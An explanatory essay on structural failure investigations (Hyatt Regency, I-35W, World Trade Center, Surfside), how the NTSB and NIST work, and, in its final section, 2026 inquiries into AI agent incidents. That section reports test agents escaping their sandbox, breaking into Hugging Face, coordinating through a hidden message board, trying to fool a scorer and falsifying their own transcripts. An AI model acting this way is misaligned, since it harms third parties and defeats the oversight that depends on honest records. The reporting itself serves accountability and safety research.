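The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, investigated at the mayor's request. For *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) loaded copies of the beams until they failed and tested pieces of the wreckage. They put P at 90 kN, including the live load the code required. The code's steel rules implied a safety factor of at least 1.67.

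| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as first drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The walkways could barely support their own weight. At the most heavily loaded connection, that weight produced a load of 84 kN, and the people on the walkways added at most 11 kN. The connection's estimated strength was only 81 kN, so its actual strength must have been slightly higher for it to last a year.

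With the original rods, the walkways would have survived that evening, because no connection would have carried more than about 51 kN, but they would still have violated the code by a wide margin. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately and did not fall, had only 53 per cent of the strength it needed. Somebody should have rejected the original design before anyone proposed changing the rods.

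### Who designed the connection

Nobody had designed the connection. Daniel Duncan, the engineer running the project, testified that he expected Havens to design it. Havens thought the connection on Duncan's drawings was already a finished design. Duncan's preliminary sketches had included load information, but the final drawings did not. Judge Smith (1988) sets out these findings in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, an appeal court opinion on the engineers' licences.

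The error could have been found at several later points. Havens sent Duncan's firm its shop drawings, the detailed drawings a steel company uses to make each part. A technician checked the sizes and materials and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but nobody did one. City officials also reviewed the plans, but the two review documents that the city attorney gave NBS concerned fire protection.

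Part of the lobby roof then collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid Duncan's firm an extra fee to check the design of the whole lobby. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. Peraza (2024) reports in *Lessons from Failures for Structural Engineers* that a workman told the architect about a three-quarter-inch sag seven weeks before the hotel opened, and nobody followed it up.

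Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan, his superior Jack Gillum and their firm. Gillum, who had put his professional seal on the drawings, argued that engineers customarily relied on the steel company to design connections. The court ruled that under state law his seal made him responsible for the connections whether or not he had designed them. Rechtien (2014) concludes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that custom may let engineers pass the work to someone else, but not the legal responsibility. The law was already in force when the walkways fell, so the court was mostly enforcing an existing rule.

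The steel industry's own rules were less clear. AISC's *Code of Standard Practice* describes how engineers and steel companies usually divide their work. Under the 1976 edition, an owner who approved a steel company's drawings accepted all responsibility for any connections the company had designed. *Connection Design Responsibility* (West, 2011) explains that the 1986 edition kept nearly the same wording and that AISC removed it only in 2000.

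Since 2010 the structural engineer has had to mark each connection to show who will complete its design: the structural engineer, an experienced detailer using tables, or a licensed engineer working for the steel company. If someone else completes the design, the structural engineer must supply the loads. A licensed engineer at the steel company must also confirm in writing that the shop drawings match the design, and the structural engineer settles any disagreement. AISC's *How the 2016 Code of Standard Practice Makes Delegated Connection Design Safe* describes how AISC divided the third option in 2016 according to who designs the reinforcement of the members at a connection.

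This procedure would have exposed the misunderstanding at the Hyatt, because an unmarked connection or a missing load is visible on the drawing. But West does not attribute the procedure to the collapse. He traces the dispute to the 1976 wording, and the third option to a request from a council of structural engineering firms. A contract can also override the code, and some owners dropped the code from their projects.

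Other lessons from the period remained advice. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives studied a series of structural failures and reported in 1984 that site inspection by the structural engineer was critical to preventing them. Concerns about liability, cost and delay are still major reasons structural engineers do not inspect sites, according to *Failure Reduction through Construction Inspections* (2022).

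### I-35W and the missing calculation

The I-35W bridge crossed the Mississippi in Minneapolis on steel trusses, frames of straight members arranged in triangles. Flat sheets of steel called gusset plates joined the members at the 112 joints of the two main trusses. On 1 August 2007 the plates at one joint gave way and the main span fell into the river, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

The bridge had become heavier since it opened in 1967. Minnesota had thickened the road deck in 1977 and installed new barriers in 1998, and on the day of the collapse a repair crew had put sand, gravel and equipment above the weak joints. But the NTSB calculated that the diagonal member at the joint that failed first was carrying only about 5 per cent more than its design load. The specifications limited stress at design load to 55 per cent of the yield stress, so the member had plenty of strength left,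 but the half-inch plates holding it did not. In early 2008 investigators reported that the plates at eight joints were half as thick as they should have been, according to American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse*.

The design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, knew how to calculate the stresses in gusset plates. It had done so for the smaller trusses under the deck, but the NTSB found no sign that it had done so for the main trusses. The firm probably had several rounds of checking, in which one engineer went over another's calculations. This can catch a wrong number, but the procedure had no explicit step for checking whether a calculation was missing.

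State and federal officials reviewed the design closely enough to object to the grade of steel and the arrangement of the rivets. Minnesota had procedures for checking consultants' calculations but did not apply them to gusset plates. Officials lacked the staff to repeat all the work and relied on the engineer's professional stamp. Ten of the 14 states that the NTSB asked about their reviews also admitted approving bridge designs that later turned out to be deficient, mostly within the previous six years.

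Minnesota had further chances to find the error when it calculated the bridge's load rating, which is how much live load the bridge could carry. It did this in 1979, twelve years after the bridge opened, and again in the 1990s. Neither calculation included the gusset plates, because AASHTO's guidance did not cover them and the usual software left them out. Engineers assumed the plates were stronger than the members they joined, and the NTSB knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates. The state believed one of the approach spans was the weakest part of the bridge.

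On 15 January 2008, ten months before its final report, the NTSB asked the Federal Highway Administration to make owners of similar truss bridges check every structural element, including gusset plates, before making changes that could significantly increase the stresses. The Highway Administration issued a technical advisory the same day that "strongly encouraged" owners to check the plates but did not require them to.

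The NTSB praised the speed of this response but wanted something more lasting. Federal regulations require states to follow AASHTO's bridge evaluation manual, so anything added to the manual is legally binding on them. The board therefore asked AASHTO to include gusset plates in the manual's load ratings, and to have owners rate new bridges before opening them. It also asked both bodies to develop a quality control programme to verify, before a design becomes final, that engineers have done all the necessary calculations correctly. Minnesota began requiring an independent review of major bridges designed by consultants.

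### Procedural rules and the five-part test

These rules can pass the test for a general rule, as the inspection standards do, even though none of them limits a physical quantity such as wind pressure.

| Part of the test | National Bridge Inspection Standards | AISC's connection rules since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Damage that nobody has noticed | A connection that nobody has designed |
| Check | A qualified inspector has reported on the bridge within the past two years | The engineer has marked one of three options for each connection |
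| Who must comply | Owners of all public bridges over 20 feet | Everyone on a project, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Enforcer | The federal government, which can withhold highway money | The parties to the contract |
| Existing stock | The main purpose of the rule | Not covered |

The fourth part fits the inspection standards least well, because a bridge is already open when its inspection is due. Federal officials can pressure the owner, and the standards require owners to post a weight limit on any bridge too weak for ordinary legal loads. AISC's rules have an equally clear check but fail the third part, because a contract can override them. The gusset plate advisory also fails the third part, because owners were free to ignore it.

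Procedural rules are useful where nobody knows what quantity to limit. This is true of much of AI, since a developer cannot calculate the likelihood that a model will misuse a password as an engineer can calculate the force in a rod. A regulator could still require a named person to run a specified test before release, record the result for inspectors and repeat the test after any major change.

A completed inspection can still miss problems that the inspectors' guidance does not cover. Minnesota inspected the I-35W bridge more often than national standards required. The bridge was officially rated "structurally deficient" for 16 years, for reasons unrelated to its gusset plates. Some of those plates had visibly bowed by 1999, but the inspectors' reference manual and training courses did not specifically mention gusset plates.

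## Who investigates collapses and how findings become code

The inquiries into the Tay Bridge, the Quebec Bridge and Ronan Point were each set up for a single disaster. The United States now has two permanent federal investigators. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, including bridge collapses, and NIST investigates building failures. Both practise forensic engineering, the investigation of how and why structures or products failed. They can compel people to hand over evidence but cannot impose rules, so their findings become code only if a regulator, a legislature or a code committee accepts them.

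### How the NTSB investigates

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aviation accidents and major marine casualties, and lets it choose which highway accidents to investigate. The NTSB investigated the I-35W collapse as a highway accident and the Key Bridge collapse as a marine one. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

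Investigators may enter the accident site, examine and test the wreckage, and inspect related records. The board can also subpoena testimony and documents, and can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas.

The NTSB doesn't have enough specialists of its own for every kind of ship, aircraft and bridge, so it designates outside organisations as parties to the investigation, including companies whose products or conduct are in question. The agency's *The Party System* requires each party to offer expertise that the investigation needs, and bars it from sending lawyers or anyone involved in litigation. The parties' staff report to the NTSB while they work on the case, and join groups that collect the facts. Each group's chairman writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB then places it in a public file called the docket.

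The parties take no part in the analysis. They may propose their own cause and recommendations, but these also go into the docket, where anyone can compare them with the evidence. NTSB staff draft the final report, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations at a public meeting. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to the NTSB's August 2024 guidance.

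An investigation is independent if the party under investigation does not control its scope, evidence or publication. The NTSB clearly controls the scope and publication. It has less control over the evidence, because a manufacturer's engineers may be the only people who can interpret a damaged component, and they know what their employer stands to lose. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the agency's independence on these grounds, and reports that fewer than 100 investigators handle more than 1,200 aviation events a year. RAND's study of the agency's aviation work, *Safety in the Skies*, recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it. That seems better, since investigators would often understand less without the manufacturer's help. An investigator of AI incidents would probably depend on the developer at least as much.

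Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine the regulators too, according to Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work*. After the I-35W collapse, the board could therefore criticise the federal guidance on gusset plates without having to defend its own work. Because of this separation, however, the board can only make recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation may lawfully refuse a recommendation addressed to the department, but must answer each one within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which is made public.

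The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* notes that NTSB proceedings do not determine liability or blame. Federal law also bars using any part of the board's report in a suit for damages. If the finding of probable cause could decide who paid, every party would have a strong reason to fight over its wording and withhold awkward facts. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports, so a company that helps the NTSB can expect to face much of the same evidence in court, though without the board's conclusion.

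### How NIST's construction safety teams work

NIST had no power to demand documents when it investigated the Hyatt walkways at the mayor's request. The weakness of such arrangements became obvious after the World Trade Center towers collapsed on 11 September 2001. The first engineers to study the collapse had trouble obtaining the building plans, and scrapyards cut up much of the steel before anyone could examine it.

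The U.S. Congress's *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) gave NIST stronger powers, which a 2012 NIST fact sheet describes as modelled on the NTSB's. The director may send a team after a building failure that killed many people or could have done so, which means the law also covers near misses. The team should deploy within 48 hours if practicable, and must include at least one NIST employee and some outside experts. In practice, NIST first sends specialists to inspect the site, and the director then decides whether to open a full investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021).

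NIST team members may enter the site, inspect design and maintenance records, test pieces of the building and take them away. Only NIST's director can sign a subpoena. If someone ignores it, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. NIST's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except NTSB and criminal investigations.

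The Act has no equivalent of the party system. NIST chooses the outside experts itself, pays them as contractors and applies conflict-of-interest rules. It must brief the public regularly and, once the report is out, release its records on request, with some exceptions. One exception covers safety information that people volunteer about matters other than the collapse, if disclosing it would discourage others from coming forward. Confidential reporting schemes for engineers address the same concern. As with the NTSB, nobody may use the report in a suit for damages.

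The report must identify the likely technical cause and recommend any necessary changes to codes and standards. It is due within 90 days of the end of the investigation, but the Act sets no time limit on the investigation. NIST must then promote its recommendations and tell Congress each year how far others have carried them out. The Act states that it gives NIST no authority to require anyone to adopt a code.

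NIST investigates very few events. It scores each candidate on several criteria, including the harm done, the feasibility of an investigation and the likely effect on codes. In the 2025 fiscal year it scored 14 events and sent a preliminary team to only one, the Los Angeles County wildfires. It then decided against a full investigation because it lacked the resources, according to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*.

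### From the World Trade Center to the building code

NIST spent three years investigating the collapse of the two towers. It concluded that the aircraft had cut through columns and knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that the fires then weakened the exposed steel until each tower fell. In 2005 it published 30 recommendations on structure, fire protection and escape.

Before a recommendation that tall buildings should be easier to leave could become a rule, someone had to write it as code language that specified a height, width or strength. They then had to persuade the members of the ICC, which publishes the model codes, to accept it. The ICC gave the review to two committees, one on terrorism-resistant buildings and the other on code technology. The chairman of the second, Baldassarra (2011), wrote in *The role of the Code Council's Code Technology Committee* that the committee wanted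 technical evidence for each change and a reasonable balance between risk and cost.

| Proposal | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A third exit stair in buildings over 420 feet | Nobody had studies showing that full evacuation required it | Adopted, but designers may provide evacuation lifts instead |
| Fireproofing that sticks more firmly to steel | The required strengths did not correspond to any defined impact or explosion | Adopted |
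| Continuous markings that guide people down the stairs in a power cut | Some buildings over 75 feet might not need them | Adopted, for existing buildings too |
| Protection against disproportionate collapse | The rule belonged in a structural standard | Rejected |
| Uniform wind tunnel tests and limits on sway | The rule belonged in a structural standard | Rejected |

The fireproofing rule turned a finding into a general requirement that is easy to check, but its pass marks rest on little evidence. A standard test measures bond strength, the force needed to pull the sprayed material off the steel. The code had required 150 pounds per square foot. The new rule kept that figure for low buildings, raised it to 430 for buildings between 75 and 420 feet, and set 1,000 for anything taller. An inspector can check these values on site, so the rule passes the second part of the five-part test. But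 nobody had shown that 1,000 pounds would keep the material in place in a particular explosion, or that 500 would not. Baldassarra's committee opposed the higher values for this reason, but the ICC's members adopted them anyway.

The third stair had a similar history. NIST argued that firefighters climbing up would obstruct people coming down, and that a spare stair would help if another failed. The committee asked for studies of how people move during a full evacuation and how reliable stairs are, but none was available. Architects and engineers of very tall buildings called the extra stair impractical because many towers have smaller floors towards the top. The members approved it, then allowed designers to omit it if they installed lifts that occupants can safely use in a fire. That exception may be sound, since lifts also help people who can't manage stairs, but it makes the rule's best-known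 requirement optional.

The proposal on disproportionate collapse had the longest record of use. NIST's February 2008 list of proposals describes it as based on provisions that had been in the British codes for a generation, meaning the rules that followed Ronan Point. The proposal failed several times. Most voting members thought it belonged in the engineers' standard for structural loads rather than the building code, and Baldassarra reported in 2011 that structural engineers were still considering it. The 2009 code did introduce ties for some high-rise buildings, chiefly those that hold very large numbers of people or provide essential services. This rule was narrower than the British one, which also covered ordinary blocks of flats.

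The first changes appeared in a 2007 supplement to the code, nearly six years after the attacks. The ICC approved 23 changes in September 2008 for its 2009 codes, according to NIST's *Safer Buildings Are Goal of New Code Changes*. Some of these had already passed at earlier hearings, according to NIST's *Changes to ICC Building and Fire Codes*. The 23 changes included making stairs 50 percent wider in new buildings with sprinklers. NIST counted another 17 changes, approved in May 2010 for the 2012 codes. The process took about a decade, including four years from the collapse to the report on the towers. NIST noted that states and cities could adopt all, some or none of the changes.

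### Champlain Towers South

Part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST opened an investigation six days later, and Florida lawmakers acted before it was finished.

No storm or explosion explained the collapse, and the building had stood for 40 years. The team considered two dozen places and ways the failure could have started. It tested concrete and steel from the debris, built full-size copies of parts of the structure and loaded them until they failed, and compared computer models with photographs and witnesses' accounts. In 2023 the team hoped to publish its report in June 2025, but NIST later moved the draft to 2026.

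NIST (2026) released its technical findings on 22 June 2026. The collapse probably began about three weeks before the building fell, at two columns in the garage under the pool deck. The deck was a flat concrete slab resting directly on columns. When such a slab carries too much load, it can crack in a ring around a column and slide down it, which engineers call punching shear. The slab around the two columns held for a while because its connections to neighbouring columns took on the load, but these were also too weak. On 24 June the deck fell and damaged the joints where it met the tower, and the failure spread upwards and sideways.

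The connections had been too weak since 1981. The design fell far short of the codes of its day, with less than half the required strength in some places, according to ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026). The builders then spaced the steel reinforcement farther apart than the drawings showed and added large planters to the pool deck that were not in the design. Later work around the pool added the weight of sand and paving. NIST named long-term corrosion as the most likely final factor, according to a transcript of its presentation. It also found some limitations in the codes, so the case combines a missing or inadequate rule, like those behind the Tay Bridge and Ronan Point collapses, with a failure to check the design, as at the Hyatt.

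Florida passed its law in May 2022, four years before these findings. Condominium blocks of three storeys or more must have a structural inspection when they are about 30 years old and every ten years after that. Their owners' associations must also save enough for major repairs. Some residents then faced large bills for years of postponed maintenance, and the state passed another law to give them more flexibility.

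The law addresses a real problem, since an engineer had reported serious damage to the pool deck slab in 2018 and the association had not repaired it when the building fell. But the inspection starts with a visual examination and goes further only if the inspector finds signs of substantial deterioration. An inspector could pass a slab that looks sound but was designed in 1981 with half the required strength. Finding that fault would take the original drawings, a new calculation and perhaps a scan to locate the steel. Congress also required inspections after the Silver Bridge collapse before the cause was known. Inspections were worth having in both cases, but neither law was designed around the cause that investigators eventually found.

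By late 2026 NIST had not published the final report or recommendations from its Champlain investigation. Its advisory committee's September 2026 agenda included a status review of the investigation, and NIST issued an update on its teams' work later that month. Once published, the recommendations will have to go through the same committees as those from the World Trade Center investigation. If they take as long, they will reach state codes in the 2030s.

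### Evidence that codes reduce losses

It is hard to show that a code has prevented a collapse, because a building that stays up leaves no evidence of whether it would have fallen without the code. Wind damage is easier to study because one hurricane hits thousands of houses of different ages at once, and insurers record the repair costs.

Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in southern Florida in 1992 and exposed years of poor construction. Florida replaced its varying local codes with a statewide code, which took effect in 2002. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used insured wind losses from 2001 to 2010 to compare houses built before and after the change. They estimated that the code reduced losses by as much as 72 per cent and that each extra dollar of construction cost saved about six dollars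 in damage.

An earlier study by the Institute for Business and Home Safety, a research body that insurers fund, looked at a single storm, Hurricane Charley in 2004. Houses built after local codes became stricter in the mid-1990s produced 60 per cent fewer claims, and the damage per square foot in each claim was 42 per cent lower. Together these figures imply a fall in expected losses of about 77 per cent:

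(1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23

The two studies found similar results using different methods and different dates for the change in the rules, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an accident of one storm or one set of claims. Its exact size is less certain. Newer houses have newer roofs, which would suffer less damage under any code, and comparing houses by year of construction can't entirely separate the effect of age from the effect of the rules. Florida also tightened its enforcement after Andrew, so part of the benefit may come from better inspection rather than the code itself.

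These figures also concern a frequent hazard. They are little help in judging whether a third stair or stronger fireproofing will save lives, because too few skyscrapers have burned since 2009 to compare buildings with and without these features. The case for a rule about rare disasters still depends on engineering calculation and on judgement about how much safety is worth paying for.

### Criticisms of the system

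The most common complaint is that the process is slow. A proposal that fails or arrives late has to wait up to three years for the ICC's next round. Baldassarra replied that his committee considered the evidence carefully and tried to let everyone affected take part. That is a fair defence of the committees but a weaker one of the whole system, because the members adopted the stair and fireproofing rules despite a lack of evidence. Much of the delay also comes earlier. After the Surfside collapse, the committees waited five years for a finding to discuss. The NTSB partly addresses this delay by issuing urgent recommendations while an investigation continues, as it did with gusset plates after the I-35W collapse.

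Critics also object to industry influence. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the ICC had an agreement with the National Association of Home Builders that reserved four of the 11 voting seats on each of two important residential committees for the builders' nominees. The usual reply is that builders know what a rule will cost and whether it can work on site, and that government members cast the final vote. The World Trade Center changes partly support this reply, since the members approved the third stair over the designers' objections. But a committee can still shape which proposals reach the final vote and in what form, so the vote doesn't show which proposals the industry had already weakened or discouraged.

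Investigators' recommendations can also fail to produce any change. The NTSB has long reported that recipients act on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, but this figure counts a new training leaflet and an expensive piece of equipment equally. In 2026 the board was in dispute with Congress over the recommendations it made after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The board needed lawmakers or regulators to make any of them compulsory.

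If investigators could impose rules, this problem would go away, but they would have to judge their own rules after the next accident. They would also have little reason to consider the burden a rule puts on people who were not involved in the last accident. The duty to reply within 90 days is a compromise, since the regulator still makes the decision but can't easily stay silent. The duty doesn't apply to the private bodies that write building codes, which could ignore NIST without giving a reason.

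Weak enforcement may be the most serious of these problems, because it undermines even good rules. Southern Florida had one of the stricter codes in the country before Hurricane Andrew, but many builders had not followed it and inspectors had not stopped them. Champlain Towers South received its permits even though its design was far below the required strength. After Andrew, insurers began to grade local building departments on their staffing, training and inspections as well as on the code they had adopted, and to consider the grades when setting premiums, which gives towns a financial reason to enforce their codes. But this doesn't help with buildings that were wrongly approved decades ago unless someone rechecks the calculations.

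## Investigations of AI agent incidents in 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code environment. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The inquiries that followed had none of the NTSB's legal powers. Most developers investigated their own agents. In the best-documented case, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also gave outside researchers access, on terms it largely set.

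### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents in the test escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It detected the agents with its own monitoring and shut them out on 13 July, two days after they had first run commands on its servers. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, specifically the FBI according to The Decoder.

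OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, where a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

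OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to make the connection, seven of them after Hugging Face had ended the attack. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's own systems.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents had been misusing OpenAI's systems for about two months. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, although OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone. OpenAI called the result a message board in its later reports.

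By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders followed up a security alert and found the same behaviour in a run of ExploitGym, the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack. They worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders took it offline and rebuilt it after finding that agents had gained administrator control, and the rebuild also erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board.

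OpenAI's responders identified the message board eight days before the investigation of the July outage began. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were. The company failed to get the information to the people who decided whether to restart. Something similar happened to the warning about the sagging walkway at the Hyatt Regency.

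OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that describe these failures differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, uses "should have" in the same sentence. Only the second wording is an admission that somebody failed to do what the company expected. In both documents, OpenAI leaves a full review of its response for later, so it has not yet explained who knew about the message board in May and June and why the warning went no further.

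### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face based its first disclosure on more than 17,000 events from its own logs, which it used AI models to sort through. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page forensic report. Fortune (2026) contrasted its detail with the seven bullet points that OpenAI published alongside it. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacker did, but its logs contained nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agents or what it had asked them to do.

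For its 37-page technical report, OpenAI examined its own systems and used AI monitors to search the records of millions of training and test runs. It found that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part.

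In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and that its report was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems. The prompt matters because it would help show whether the agents were told to succeed by any means or ignored their limits, which are different problems.

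The outside investigation partly fills this gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions clearly limited each agent to one way of attacking its target and warned that it would fail if it used another. The agents therefore broke an explicit rule.

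METR and Redwood worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts turned up between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

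Early on 12 July, while the attack was still spreading, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers think some outside process killed the agents, but they do not know what it was, so the attack may have faded partly by luck.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow anyone to reach the flag. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym, that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are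 impossible to attack in the intended way. Both figures can be right, since an agent may get the correct flag by a forbidden route.

METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's in July, assumed instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

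OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not help them pass. In its summary post, OpenAI accepts that many agents kept attacking after they had the right flag, but it still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver.

The disagreement affects what other developers should learn. If the agents wanted answers, a developer could protect the next test by keeping the answers off the internet. On METR's account, this would have made little difference, and it would be more useful to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them. METR's account has better support because it is based on what the agents wrote at the time and explains why they continued for days after solving the flag problem.

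Neither explanation accounts for why these models went so far when a task was impossible. OpenAI looked for the cause in training and found that, during one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to access, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training sometimes rewarded agents that succeeded this way, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. This could be a root cause, since correcting it might prevent many kinds of incident besides attacks on Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the account.

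OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. Its claim therefore shows that the agents' reasoning contained clear signs of trouble, but not that the monitors it had in early July would have recognised them.

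### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the outside investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the arrangement on 29 July and said that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their engagement, which they did.

OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. The researchers could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs were also out of scope.

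OpenAI chose the first date because an agent first gained administrator control of the package service that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates suit a study of the attack itself, but they leave out the warning in May and the six days in which agents moved through OpenAI's own systems before anyone noticed. Both are essential to understanding why the company did not stop the agents.

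OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the researchers asked. To see how much was missing, the researchers tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The researchers then traced 93 out of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

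This exchange reflects well on both sides, but the arrangement was fragile. During the last visit, the researchers discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts had been changed, and as far as METR could tell, the changes were all small and obvious tests. A team that left after the first two days would have missed this and trusted the transcripts too much.

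The outside researchers could not question or rerun the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too. The outside researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The three investigators also had far more text than they could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR reported that the model made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule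 it out.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

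### Was it independent?

Critics say OpenAI gained the credit for an independent investigation without accepting the scrutiny of one, because it chose the dates, restricted the questions, could strike out text, and can decline to invite the same people next time. They also object that three researchers were too few, and that using a model involved in the attack to analyse it would fail badly if models ever covered for one another.

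In its report, METR stands by its conclusions on the seven questions. It praises OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and for bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR concedes that it depends on good relations with AI companies. Its researchers write that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. In its own publications, OpenAI simply describes the investigation as independent.

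OpenAI, the company under investigation, had a large say in the scope, evidence and publication, so the investigation was not independent in the sense used for accident investigations. Its findings about the agents' behaviour still deserve a good deal of trust, because the researchers contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the attack and proved that the company's first sets of transcripts were incomplete. An inquiry controlled by OpenAI would probably have done neither. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI did not let the researchers ask some questions.

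### Agents and the people who ran them

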